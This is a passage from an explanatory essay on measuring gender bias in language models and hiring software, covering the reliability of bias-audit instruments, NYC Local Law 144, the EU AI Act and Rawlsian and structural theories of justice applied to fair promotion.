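(The Spearman-Brown formula exaggerates negative correlations, which is how Discrim-Eval's figure falls below −1. Any negative value here means that the instrument gave no usable ranking.)

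The average size of bias ignores the sign of each model's score. All eight averages have 95% intervals above zero, so Guey and colleagues conclude that eight of the ten instruments detected occupational gender bias. This is a weak test, because random error alone pushes an average of unsigned scores above zero. Two unbiased models that scored +0.1 and −0.1 by chance would average 0 with the signs and 0.1 without them.

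The signed scores are better evidence. For the first five instruments in the table, the sign stayed the same in at least 95% of random resamples of the items, so it is unlikely to result from a chance selection of items. For Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval, the sign stayed the same in only 52% and 51% of resamples, close to the 50% expected by chance. BOLD's sign was fairly stable, but its score was too small to matter.

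The instruments did not rank the models consistently. Guey and colleagues ranked nine models by the size of their bias, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4 because it had refused every Hiring item. W, which measures agreement among the rankings, was 0.07. When they shuffled the rankings at random 20,000 times, W averaged 0.12 and was at least 0.07 in 83% of the shuffles (p = 0.83).

An employer choosing between Mistral Large and GPT-5.2 could call either one less biased and cite a real audit in support. Mistral Large had the most stereotyped results of the ten models on Marked Personas (0.75) and WinoBias (0.83), but its Hiring score was exactly 0. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score on Marked Personas (0.16), but its Hiring score was among the furthest from 0 (−0.62).

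With so few models and instruments, W would have needed to exceed 0.23 to be statistically significant, so the study rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

### Why BBQ and BiasAsker found almost nothing

The other two instruments, BBQ and BiasAsker, use direct questions about stereotypes. BBQ gives the model a text and a question that the text does not contain enough information to answer. In an invented example, a man and a woman are waiting in an office, and the question is which of them is the secretary. The unbiased answer is "unknown". BiasAsker has the model compare two groups, and the neutral answer is that they are equal.

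Frontier models nearly always give the neutral answer, so their scores cluster near zero and the tests barely distinguish them. Differences between models accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in BBQ scores. On BiasAsker, the median model answered "equal" 98% of the time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time, and its other answers tended to favour women.

Guey and colleagues infer that training has mostly removed bias from answers to such direct questions. The same models were biased when they described people or chose between candidates, so a clean result on BBQ is poor evidence that a model is unbiased elsewhere. Saturation also depends on the models and the topic. Adding weaker models to the comparison raised the share of variation in BBQ scores due to differences between models to 10.8%, and even the frontier models' scores varied widely on questions about age.

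### Forced choices and free writing

The direction of the bias depended largely on how the model had to respond. It tended to favour women when it had to pick a candidate or take a side on a statement, but to follow the stereotype when it described a person freely or interpreted a pronoun. Guey and colleagues call the first result over-correction and suggest that a model's default output and its decisions under pressure are separate targets for debiasing.

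This contrast is tentative. Guey and colleagues designed both instruments whose results clearly favoured women, BiasLab and Hiring, and Hiring has only 12 items. OpinionQA also forces the model to take a position, yet its results followed the stereotype, and Discrim-Eval's decisions had no overall direction. The two ends of the scale are also not exact opposites. A model that makes every nurse a woman matches the stereotype without favouring men, so it could write many female characters, over-correct in hiring and still get a positive score for its stories.

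The results for hiring are nevertheless credible because other researchers found the same tendency in swap tests with far more cases. The tendency also extends to social class. When Guey and colleagues repeated the Hiring test with candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. But when the candidates differed in age, the models tended to choose the younger one, in line with the stereotype, so forced choices do not always produce over-correction.

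### Do the instruments measure different things?

The instruments produce different rankings, perhaps because frontier models are so similar that noise determines their order, or perhaps because the instruments measure different kinds of bias. To distinguish between these explanations, Guey and colleagues added GPT-3.5 and five small open models, expecting that larger differences between models would be easier to measure.

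Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between instruments stayed low, with W at 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, neither better than chance. Only two of the six instruments in this comparison rated the weaker models as more biased on average. Guey and colleagues conclude that the instruments probably measure different things, but they do not call this proof.

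The control does not separate the explanations as well as the paper suggests. Noise limits how closely two instruments can agree, even if they measure the same thing. The highest expected correlation between their scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for BiasLab and OpinionQA is √(0.22 × 0.13), or about 0.17. Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval still had negative reliability after the weaker models were added, and the control left out Hiring and WinoBias, the two most reliable instruments. Most of the instruments in the control were therefore still too noisy for their scores to correlate strongly. The difference in direction between forced choices and free writing is stronger evidence that they measure different things.

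The reliability estimates are uncertain. For Hiring, the 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.97. All the items were in English. Because Guey and colleagues rebuilt the instruments, their versions may not behave exactly like the originals.

The audits also showed no significant agreement on social class (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). Agreement on age was statistically significant (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but this result was based on seven models and disappeared when the researchers excluded the two instruments on which age scores hardly varied.

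More items would reduce the noise. To raise reliability from r to a target r*, an instrument must be k times as long, where

k = r*(1 − r)/(r(1 − r*)).

To reach 0.8, Hiring would need about 38 items instead of 12, Marked Personas 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. Longer instruments would make each ranking more reliable, but they could not make two instruments agree if one measures how a model writes about people and the other measures how it chooses between them.

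### How many queries does an audit need?

Longer audits cost more because companies usually charge for each query to a model, and they may also limit the number of queries. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the gap between women's and men's selection rates to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and both rates are near 50%. With simple random sampling, this takes about 4,800 cases for each gender. Halving the margin of error to 1 point would take four times as many.

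Active auditing reduces the number of queries by choosing each batch based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measured differences in AUC. For a model that scores biographies, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen surgeon gets a higher "surgeon" score than a randomly chosen person with another job. The auditor computes it separately for women and men and takes the difference.

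In their method, the auditor starts with a small sample that covers both women and men, then trains two small stand-in models that approximately reproduce the answers received so far. One model has the largest possible gap between the two groups and the other has the smallest, so the true gap should lie between them. The auditor next queries the texts on which the two models' answers differ most, retrains the models with the new answers and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

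| Audited model | Allowed error | Queries with active auditing | Queries with stratified random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, scoring biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, scoring biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving in queries was for a detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini is the more realistic test, but its true gaps between women and men were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who reported a gap of zero without making any queries would have been within 0.05 of the true value. The fivefold saving at the stricter tolerance of 0.02 is more meaningful, although an error of that size is still large compared with the gaps themselves.

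Active auditing also needs considerable computing power, which small organisations may lack, and it cannot correct the flaws of the metric. AUC is bias-preserving, because a model that reproduces the labels perfectly has an AUC of 1 for both genders, even if those labels are biased.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend reporting the range of plausible gaps instead of a pass or fail. A regulator could then declare a violation only if the whole range lay above the legal limit. If the limit were 0.04 and the range ran from 0.01 to 0.05, the auditor would need more queries to reach a verdict. However, the range can miss the true gap. It did so more often for GPT-4.1-mini than for the hate-speech detector, probably because the stand-ins matched the larger model less closely.

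An audit's result depends on which cases the auditor uses, as well as how many. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues divided online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who all measured the same model's statistical parity gap. The middle 90% of their results spanned 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the auditors had similar comments, and 1.81 when the comments differed greatly. In the second case, many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong. Pooling the auditors' counts and then calculating one gap gives the correct figure for the combined data, but averaging their separate gaps does not.

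### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculation. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor computes each category's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected category. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

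If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 women and 100 men, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet an employer who interviews only the top 20 candidates would interview no women.

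Small samples also make impact ratios imprecise. In the rule's own example, a tool scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit", and 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.60 to 1.13, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight advantage to a large disadvantage for women. The ratio for Asian women is 0.33, based on only 12 applicants.

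The law does not require a confidence interval or set a pass mark. Under the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer need not take any particular action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The guidance also bars auditors from using software to infer applicants' sex or ethnicity, which prevents misclassification but leaves out people who did not state them. The law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to contact, so a recruiter's program that overlooked a female surgeon because her biography read as feminine would not need an audit.

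Employers that use the same tool can pool their data for a single audit, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Suppose the tool selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men at one employer, and 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men at another. The pooled impact ratio is 1.00, although women are half as likely as men to be selected at the first employer. Pooling gives a more precise estimate for the tool's overall use, but it can hide a disparity at the employer a candidate applies to.

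Evidence on compliance is limited and discouraging. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misdirected 75% of them. The department had testified that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to compensate. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. These findings concern whether companies followed the rules for audits, so they do not show how many of the tools were biased.

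### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Their providers must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The Act prescribes no fairness metric or threshold. Technical standards should supply more detail, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this delay as one reason for amending the Act.

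The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for recruitment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply, so there is no record of compliance to examine. The new date is fixed even if the standards are still not ready, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

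The amendment also allows more organisations to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. EU law counts ethnicity, health and sexual orientation as sensitive, but not gender, so the change matters less for comparing women with men than for comparing, for example, women of different ethnic groups. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk, so a developer whose chatbot writes stereotyped bedtime stories does not have to audit them under this provision.

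### Which uses of audit scores does the evidence support?

A regulator can reasonably treat a clear, repeatable gap on one instrument as a reason to investigate. A score near zero does not show that an investigation is unnecessary, because the instrument may be saturated or may test the wrong kind of output. An auditor also cannot assume that a bias found in one kind of task runs in the same direction in another. A developer who saw only the Hiring results and tried to remove the preference for women might leave the stereotypes in the model's stories unchanged or even strengthen them.

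Guey and colleagues argue that both laws assume audit scores are comparable enough to rank models. This is doubtful for Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish a ratio for the tool they use but does not require anyone to rank tools. Buyers who compare the published ratios can still be misled, because auditors apply the same formula to different applicants. A vendor may have a ratio of 0.95 only because the employers it served had better-qualified female applicants.

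An employer choosing between two tools could run both on the same large set of its own past applications. Different audits would then not need to agree, because the employer wants to know about one decision, not about bias in general. The result would still need a confidence interval, and it would apply only to that employer's jobs and applicants. As in a swap test, the employer should report refusals separately. Guey and colleagues consider Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to choose between candidates by name alone arguably correct, but counting its refusals as unbiased decisions would give it a perfect score even though it made no choices.

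## Why do principles made for a just society mislead when norms are unjust?

An employer with a reliable audit score still has to decide whether the gap it measures is an injustice, and what to do about it. Gender would plausibly make no difference to promotion in a fair society, but it doesn't follow that a fair employer should ignore gender now. People often draw that conclusion because they decide such questions by imagining a fair society. Political philosophers have examined this kind of mistake closely, mostly in arguments about the work of John Rawls.

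### Rawls's ideal and nonideal theory

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argued they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would accept social and economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair opportunity to reach the better positions, and only if the inequalities benefited the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle. His principles apply to the "basic structure" of society, its major institutions and how they work together.

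Rawls worked out these principles as ideal theory, under two assumptions. The first, strict compliance, is that nearly everyone does what justice requires of them. The second, favourable conditions, is that the society is not too poor, or otherwise too badly placed, to have just institutions. Even under these assumptions, people still respond to material incentives.

Nonideal theory concerns what to do when these assumptions fail. Rawls considered its problems more pressing but thought philosophers had to work out the ideal first, as a target for reform and a standard for judging existing institutions. He also required reforms to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work. Rawls therefore did not hold that people in an unjust society should simply act as if it were just.

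### Fairness metrics as small ideal theories

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) argues that most research on fair algorithms is small-scale ideal theory. Researchers start with a picture of fair treatment, such as a world in which gender makes no difference to who is selected. They turn this picture into a formula for the gap between women and men, then adjust the model to reduce that gap while losing as little accuracy as possible. This approach treats the gap as the measure of injustice and closing it as the remedy.

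Different metrics idealise different things. A developer who enforces statistical parity requires one decision in this world to produce a result expected in a fair world. An auditor who relies on equalized odds assumes something close to strict compliance, because the labels are a sound standard only if the people who wrote them judged women and men fairly. The auditor therefore treats the labels as just even when they reflect a gender norm.

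In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), Hertweck, Heitz and Loi do not accept that group metrics represent ideals. They point out that ideals of distribution usually concern individuals, such as the ideal that every suitable person gets a promotion. No real system achieves this, and in their view group metrics measure whether a system's failures fall more heavily on one group.

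This correction is useful, but it doesn't remove the problem with labels. Suppose managers labelled 400 men and 200 women suitable, and a model misses 100 of those men and 50 of those women and selects nobody without that label. It seems to miss men and women at the same rate, 25%. But if the managers overlooked another 200 suitable women, the model has missed 250 of 400 suitable women, or more than 60%. To count departures from the ideal, an auditor has to know who would have been promoted in a fair process.

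Fazelpour and Lipton also object that a comparison between groups can miss an injustice that affects everyone. A judge who denied parole to every prisoner, whatever the facts of the case, would treat all groups equally but still be unjust to many prisoners. A company that never promoted anyone would also satisfy statistical parity.

Most metrics also give the same result whichever group is behind. An impact ratio of 0.5 could describe women applying to a building firm or men applying to a nursery school. Gheaus (2016), in *Gender and Distributive Justice*, notes that gender norms create obstacles for both, but that the jobs men find hard to enter tend to have lower pay and status. Both gaps may be unjust, but their consequences differ.

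### Gender-blind promotion when care is unequally shared

Fazelpour and Lipton mainly argue against a naive use of ideals, in which people treat every gap between the actual world and the ideal as an injustice and every policy that narrows the gap as progress. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's discussion of race-blind policies in the United States. Someone using ideals naively could conclude that because a just society would ignore race, ending race-conscious policies brings that society closer, even when those policies exist to counteract earlier racial injustice. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that people who reason this way ignore how a disparity arose, who is responsible for it and what effects the proposed remedy will have.

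The gender-blind promotion example shows why each of these matters. Women were twice as likely as men to have taken a long career break, and people who had taken one had a 10% chance of promotion, compared with 60% for everyone else. The rule ignored gender but promoted half as many women as men. If women and men had shared care equally, so that 60% of each had taken a break, the same rule would have promoted 30% of each.

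The gap therefore arose because the company penalised breaks in a society that expects mothers to take them. The company already ignores gender when it promotes people, so telling it to do so changes nothing.

The ideal also leaves open who should act. Under strict compliance, fathers do their share of the care and governments make that possible, so the employer has nothing to make up for. But Gheaus notes that many countries offer parental leave only or mainly to women. Although the company did not decide who would stay at home with the children, it is at least responsible for deciding how much a break would count. Whether it must also make up for what families and governments have failed to do is a harder moral question, and Fazelpour and Lipton point out that nobody can answer it from a table of correct and mistaken predictions.

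A gender-blind rule can even strengthen the norm that produced the gap. Suppose one parent in a couple has to take a break, and a promotion would raise his pay by 10,000 euros and hers by 8,000. The break lowers either parent's chance of promotion by 50 percentage points, so it costs the couple 5,000 euros in expected pay if he takes it and 4,000 if she does. They have a financial reason to choose her, even if neither thinks that caring is women's work. Her career then falls further behind his, which makes the same choice more likely next time.

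A target for the number of women promoted might not help those who took breaks. The company could meet it by promoting the 80 women with unbroken careers whom it had passed over. Women's promotion rate would rise from 20% to 28%, but no woman who had taken a break would benefit.

Fazelpour and Lipton describe a similar problem in data on applications to a graduate programme in computer science. In 2018, Lipton and two other researchers studied methods that equalise selection rates without using gender directly. To reach parity, such a method favoured applicants with characteristics associated with women, such as an interest in human–computer interaction. It penalised applicants, including women, in subfields with a higher share of men, such as machine learning.

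| Subfield | Applicants | Women admitted before and after | Men admitted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–computer interaction | 60 women, 20 men | 15, then 24 | 5, then 8 |
| Machine learning | 40 women, 80 men | 20, then 16 | 40, then 32 |
| Both | 100 women, 100 men | 35, then 40 | 45, then 40 |

The programme reaches exact parity but admits fewer women in machine learning, where they are already scarce. Fazelpour and Lipton warn that a rule like this could also steer women towards subfields where they are already well represented.

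The case shows that closing a gap can backfire, but not how often it does. The harm also depends on enforcing two ideals at once, parity and blindness to gender. If the programme could use gender directly, it could admit more women in both subfields, so the harm comes at least as much from requiring blindness as from seeking parity.

### What ideal theory leaves out

The philosopher Charles Mills (2005) argued in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* that ideal theorists' neglect of oppression was no accident, because ideal theory reflects the position of privileged groups and helps preserve that position. Philosophers who begin with a society free of oppression have no reason to study how oppression works, and they tend to picture institutions such as the family as functioning properly. "Can it possibly serve the interests of women to ignore female subordination?" he asked. According to Stanley's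 *The legacy of Charles Mills*, Mills objected that philosophers had treated real injustices as incidental rather than structural.

Fairness metrics can serve this purpose in a small way. Fazelpour and Lipton report that the hiring-software company Pymetrics used statistical parity alone to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". Such a claim can protect a company from criticism even if its software rewards applicants for conforming to a gender norm.

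Mills's charge is mainly about the effects of ideal theory, which are difficult to establish, and a principle can be convenient for privileged people and still be true. Barrett (2026) is largely critical of ideal theory in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, but considers the charge speculative and notes that some philosophers have used ideal theory to oppose injustices against marginalised groups. Others have made the opposite charge, that nonideal theorists who look only for the next practical improvement may never question institutions that need radical change. For example, an auditor who keeps adjusting promotion scores might never ask why senior jobs require such long hours.

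Feminist critics of Rawls object more specifically to his treatment of the family. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) quotes a passage in which Rawls includes the family in the basic structure, but Rawls did not apply his principles directly to how families divide their work. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Susan Moller Okin objected that he assumed that families were just, even though the unequal division of care at home limits women's opportunities elsewhere.

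This omission matters more in countries where the law already treats women and men alike. Gheaus argues that everyday choices that reflect gender norms explain much of the remaining inequality there. If principles of justice apply only to institutions, they may not cover a couple's decision about who will work part-time. Some philosophers, including G. A. Cohen, have therefore argued that these principles also apply to individual behaviour.

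Evidence that the women chose their career breaks doesn't show that the company's penalty is fair. A defender of the company could cite their choice, since most theories of justice accept inequalities that result from free choices. One answer is that choices shaped by gender norms are not really free, but Gheaus finds it debatable whether norms undermine autonomy to that extent. She thinks the more serious problem is what the choice requires a woman to give up. Even if she freely decides to raise children, it may be unfair that she has to give up her career to do it.

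These critics still have ideals. Gheaus, for example, writes that a gender-just society would be free of norms that generate inequality. Rawls's own principles may also require more than gender-blind promotion. Gabriel explains that under fair equality of opportunity, people of similar ability should have roughly similar prospects, whatever their sex or class. If the women who took breaks were as able as the men who didn't, the company's rule fails this test, even though it ignores gender.

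### Can Rawls's theory judge a single output?

Gabriel argues that AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or welfare support are now part of the basic structure of society, because they profoundly affect people's lives. If so, Rawls's principles apply to them. In *Justice and AI Fairness*, Silva (2025) argues that Rawls's theory is unsuited to judging particular biased outputs, such as a low rating for a woman's CV.

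Silva's argument relies on A. John Simmons's interpretation of Rawls. On this reading, the purpose of nonideal theory is to move a whole society towards justice, so removing a particular injustice matters only if it serves that purpose. Silva gives the example of a classroom in which the teacher has declared blue-eyed children superior. If ending this practice would provoke the blue-eyed children to attack the others and take away more of their liberties, Rawls's theory could forbid ending it. By the same reasoning, the theory could permit leaving a sexist practice in place.

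This is less alarming than it sounds, because Rawls's conditions for reform require each step towards justice to be morally permissible itself. But Silva notes that even Simmons finds these conditions vague. They would not help much in deciding whether a single CV rating was wrong.

Gabriel and Silva disagree less than they seem to, because Gabriel writes about systems and Silva about outputs. Rawls's theory may be of little use for judging one rating, but it could apply to a hiring tool that thousands of employers use. A chatbot that writes bedtime stories is a harder case, because Gabriel considers it unclear how far the principles extend to systems outside the major political and economic institutions.

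Silva also criticises researchers who apply the difference principle to groups defined by gender or race. Some have used it to justify choosing the model that does best for the group it serves worst. Suppose one hiring tool overlooks 10% of suitable men and 30% of suitable women, while another overlooks 20% of both. This rule favours the second tool, because the worst-served group does better under it.

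Silva objects that Rawls's least advantaged group consists of the people with the least income and wealth. If the tool selects senior managers, the women it overlooks may be much richer than most men in the country. Hertweck and colleagues likewise note that Rawls illustrated the principle by comparing social classes.

The objection is mostly right, although Rawls's view was somewhat broader. Gabriel notes that the principle's goods include the social bases of self-respect, and Rawls accepted that sex could define a disadvantaged position where basic rights were unequal. Choosing the model that does best for the worst-served group may still be sensible, but supporters need to defend that choice on its merits rather than rely on Rawls.

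### Does nonideal theory need an ideal?

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen questioned whether people need a theory of perfect justice to reduce injustice. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argued that knowing Everest is the highest mountain does not help us compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Similarly, according to openDemocracy's account of the book, considering the Mona Lisa perfect does not settle whether a Picasso is better than a Van Gogh. In Valentini's summary, Sen claims that knowing what a perfect society would look like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing imperfect ones.

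The promotion case supports Sen. If breaks to care for a child have no effect on how well people work, an employer who believes that such a break should not end someone's career can see that it would be fairer to stop penalising these breaks. The employer does not need to describe a perfectly just society first.

A review in La Vie des idées suggests the reply that everyone knows how to measure mountains, but much of the work in a theory of justice is deciding what to measure. This is true, but a standard of measurement is not a description of a perfect society. Barrett develops the point with the example of oppression. Once we know how to tell which of two societies has less oppression, we can rank them directly, and the idea of a society with none adds nothing to the ranking.

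Simmons (2010), in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, defends Rawls's view that nonideal theory needs an ideal as its target. He also compares reform to climbing mountains. A climber who always takes the nearest uphill path may end up on a minor peak, far from the highest one. Similarly, a reform can improve matters now but make a larger improvement harder later.

Suppose the company offers mothers a slower career track with shorter hours. More of them might stay and win promotion, which would be better than the present rule. But a track for mothers alone would reinforce the expectation that mothers, rather than fathers, care for children. An employer who compared only next year's promotion rates would miss this effect. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues more generally that choosing between present and future justice, or between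 competing principles, requires a theory of the ideal.

Barrett replies that we seldom know which institutions would be ideal or which steps would lead to them, and that our view of them is likely to change along the way. It therefore rarely makes sense to accept a definite injustice now for the sake of a distant ideal. In the career track example, the employer can recognise that the norm about mothers is harmful and predict that the track would strengthen it, without knowing whether every couple in a perfectly just society would divide care equally. Simmons is right that small improvements can block larger ones, but this is mainly a reason to include long-term effects in the comparisons that Sen recommends.

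### Are the principles false, incomplete or misapplied?

A critic could call the principle that gender should make no difference to who is promoted false, incomplete or misapplied. It would be false if gender ought to matter even in a just society. It would be incomplete if it were true of a just society but didn't settle what an employer should do in an unjust one. A person misapplies it by treating a description of a just society as an instruction to follow now. Critics of ideal theory can easily establish one of these claims and appear to have established another.

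None of these arguments shows that the principle is false. Most of the examples concern societies in which people do not comply with justice, so they cannot refute a claim about a society in which people do. Okin's objection comes closest to showing that an ideal is false. If Rawls's principles implied that a society could be perfectly just while women did nearly all the unpaid care because everyone expected them to, they would be wrong about perfect justice. But Okin wanted to extend Rawls's theory to the family rather than reject it, and a Rawlsian who interprets fair equality of opportunity as Gabriel does could agree that such a society is unjust.

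The case that ideal principles are incomplete is much stronger. They do not determine who must act when others fail to do their share, or which gap to close when closing one widens another. Fazelpour and Lipton see the mathematical conflict between fairness metrics as an example. A model could satisfy the conflicting metrics together if women and men had the same base rates, but a company controls only its own decisions, so it cannot remove every disparity that other people and institutions have produced.

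Base rates can differ without injustice, as when a disease is more common in one sex. Fazelpour and Lipton therefore go too far when they describe the conflict as confirmation that we do not live in an ideal world. The conflict shows that a list of desirable parities is not enough to guide action, whether or not the society is unjust.

The promotion and admissions cases are examples of misapplication, and they share the structure of what economists call the problem of the second best. When one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the other conditions may make things worse. In Barrett's example, someone whose favourite drink is gin and tonic may, if it is unavailable, prefer rum and coke to gin and coke, even though gin and coke has more in common with their favourite. Similarly, a just society might not need a programme that helps mothers return to work, but a company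 that abolished its programme to resemble that society more closely in this one respect would leave the mothers worse off.

The main mistake is therefore using ideals as direct instructions. Following Anderson, Fazelpour and Lipton suggest treating them as hypotheses about how to solve particular problems. Gender-blind promotion would then be one proposed remedy for discrimination, and evidence that it leaves behind women who took career breaks would count against it. They would judge a remedy by how well it deals with the complaints of the people affected. This test is sensible but can miss the effects of a norm that people have learned to accept. If women expect a career break to end their chances of promotion, few may complain when it does.

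## How can an audit be designed for a society with unjust norms?

If ideals of fairness are hypotheses about how to solve a problem, an audit has to test them in the society that has the problem. Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* describes six ways to study fairness in machine learning without assuming a just society. Three change how auditors specify or use an ideal, and three start from the facts of the setting. Each would change the audit of the company whose model promotes 40% of men and 20% of women because it penalises career breaks.

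A negativist audit starts from a wrong that people can recognise without agreeing on what fair promotion would look like. It would check whether employees lose promotions because of breaks that don't affect their work. A comparativist audit ranks the procedures the company could adopt, including its present one, and recommends the best even if none reaches parity. A transitional audit keeps parity or another ideal as a long-term target, and checks whether each step leads towards it with acceptable drawbacks. Auditors have to repeat the measurements, because a change that narrows a gap today can later harm the group it first helped.

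The fact-based approaches each drop a convenient assumption. To avoid what Sahlgren calls "upstream idealization", which ignores past injustice and its effects on the data, the auditor would investigate why 80% of the women but only 40% of the men had taken breaks. "Downstream idealization" ignores what happens between a score and a decision. Since managers may misread or overrule a score, the auditor would count promotions as well as the model's recommendations.

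In a partial-compliance audit, the auditor expects some people not to do their share and asks what others then owe. Sahlgren cites three views on what they owe. If fathers and governments do too little about childcare, for example, the employer's duty to mothers might stay the same, grow to cover the shortfall, or lapse.

Sahlgren considers the approaches complementary, but they can lead to different conclusions. For example, an auditor using the comparativist approach might accept the slower career track for mothers, while one using the transitional approach might reject it for strengthening the norm.

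### Structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young described how such a disparity can arise without any individual wrongdoing. In her account, structural injustice exists when social processes expose large groups to domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while widening the opportunities of others. In her example, a mother named Sandy becomes homeless because of high rents, a security deposit and the distance between affordable housing and her job, although no landlord or official has mistreated her. At the company, a couple's decision about childcare, the law on parental leave and a rule about continuous experience could similarly combine to produce the disparity.

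Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, apply this account to AI. They consider an AI system biased when it interacts with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. The same model can therefore be biased in one society and harmless in another. Under a strict reading of this definition, the promotion model would not be biased, because it copies the managers' decisions without making inequalities worse. But Lin and Chen also want developers to ask whether a system reproduces existing imbalances of power, as the promotion model does.

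A medical example shows what an auditor can do about biased labels. Poorer patients and patients of colour report more pain from knee arthritis than doctors' readings of their X-rays would predict. Pierson and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from a diverse group of patients, using the patients' own pain reports as labels instead of doctors' diagnoses. Its predictions explained much more of the difference in pain than the doctors' readings did, because the X-rays contained information that doctors missed when following the standard guidelines. An employer could similarly replace managers' ratings with a measure that the norm affects less, such as project results that reviewers judge without seeing anyone's career history.

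Young also held that everyone whose actions sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. What each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. Lin and Chen acknowledge that critics find this too vague. An audit can make it more specific by recording who controls each part of the process. For example, the company decides how much a break counts, and the government decides how much leave fathers get.

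### Green's two places to intervene

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines only the inputs and outputs of a single decision. His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, has three steps. First, the auditor asks whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary metrics are appropriate. Otherwise, the auditor's second step is to look for reforms to what happens before and after the decision, and the third is to consider whether an algorithm could help with them.

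Green's "relational response" reduces the disparity that exists before the decision, and his "structural response" reduces what the decision costs people who do badly in it. In the promotion case, the two correspond to separate factors in the gap:

gap = (women's share with a break − men's share with a break) × (promotion rate without a break − promotion rate with one)

= (80% − 40%) × (60% − 10%) = 20 percentage points.

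The formula holds because women and men with the same career history have the same promotion rate. Better parental leave for fathers would shrink the first factor, and a smaller penalty for career breaks would shrink the second. The gap closes if either factor reaches zero.

Green presents these reforms as a way to escape the mathematical conflict between fairness metrics. The relational response does escape the conflict if it makes the groups' base rates equal. The structural response leaves the conflict in place but makes it matter less. Neither settles which metric an employer should satisfy while the base rates still differ. Green acknowledges that his questions have no precise answers and are politically contested.

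### Why equal numbers can leave a stereotype in place

The audit needs a further change for stories and pictures, because their faults often don't concern who gets what. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that most research on fair AI assumes distributive equality, the view that fairness means sharing goods and opportunities equally. That view explains what is wrong when someone loses a job because of a biased model, but not what is wrong with a stereotype.

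Kong draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea of relational equality, which holds that people should relate to one another as equals rather than as superiors and inferiors. Anderson distinguishes three kinds of hierarchy. In hierarchies of esteem, stereotypes stigmatise a group; in hierarchies of standing, institutions give a group's interests less weight; and in hierarchies of domination, people are subject to unaccountable power. A stereotype can support a hierarchy of esteem even if it is statistically accurate.

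Esteem exists only between people, so nobody can divide it up and hand it out. Suppose a model writes 50 stories about female surgeons and 50 about male surgeons, and in every story a woman defers to a male colleague. The counts are equal, but the stories still portray women as subordinate.

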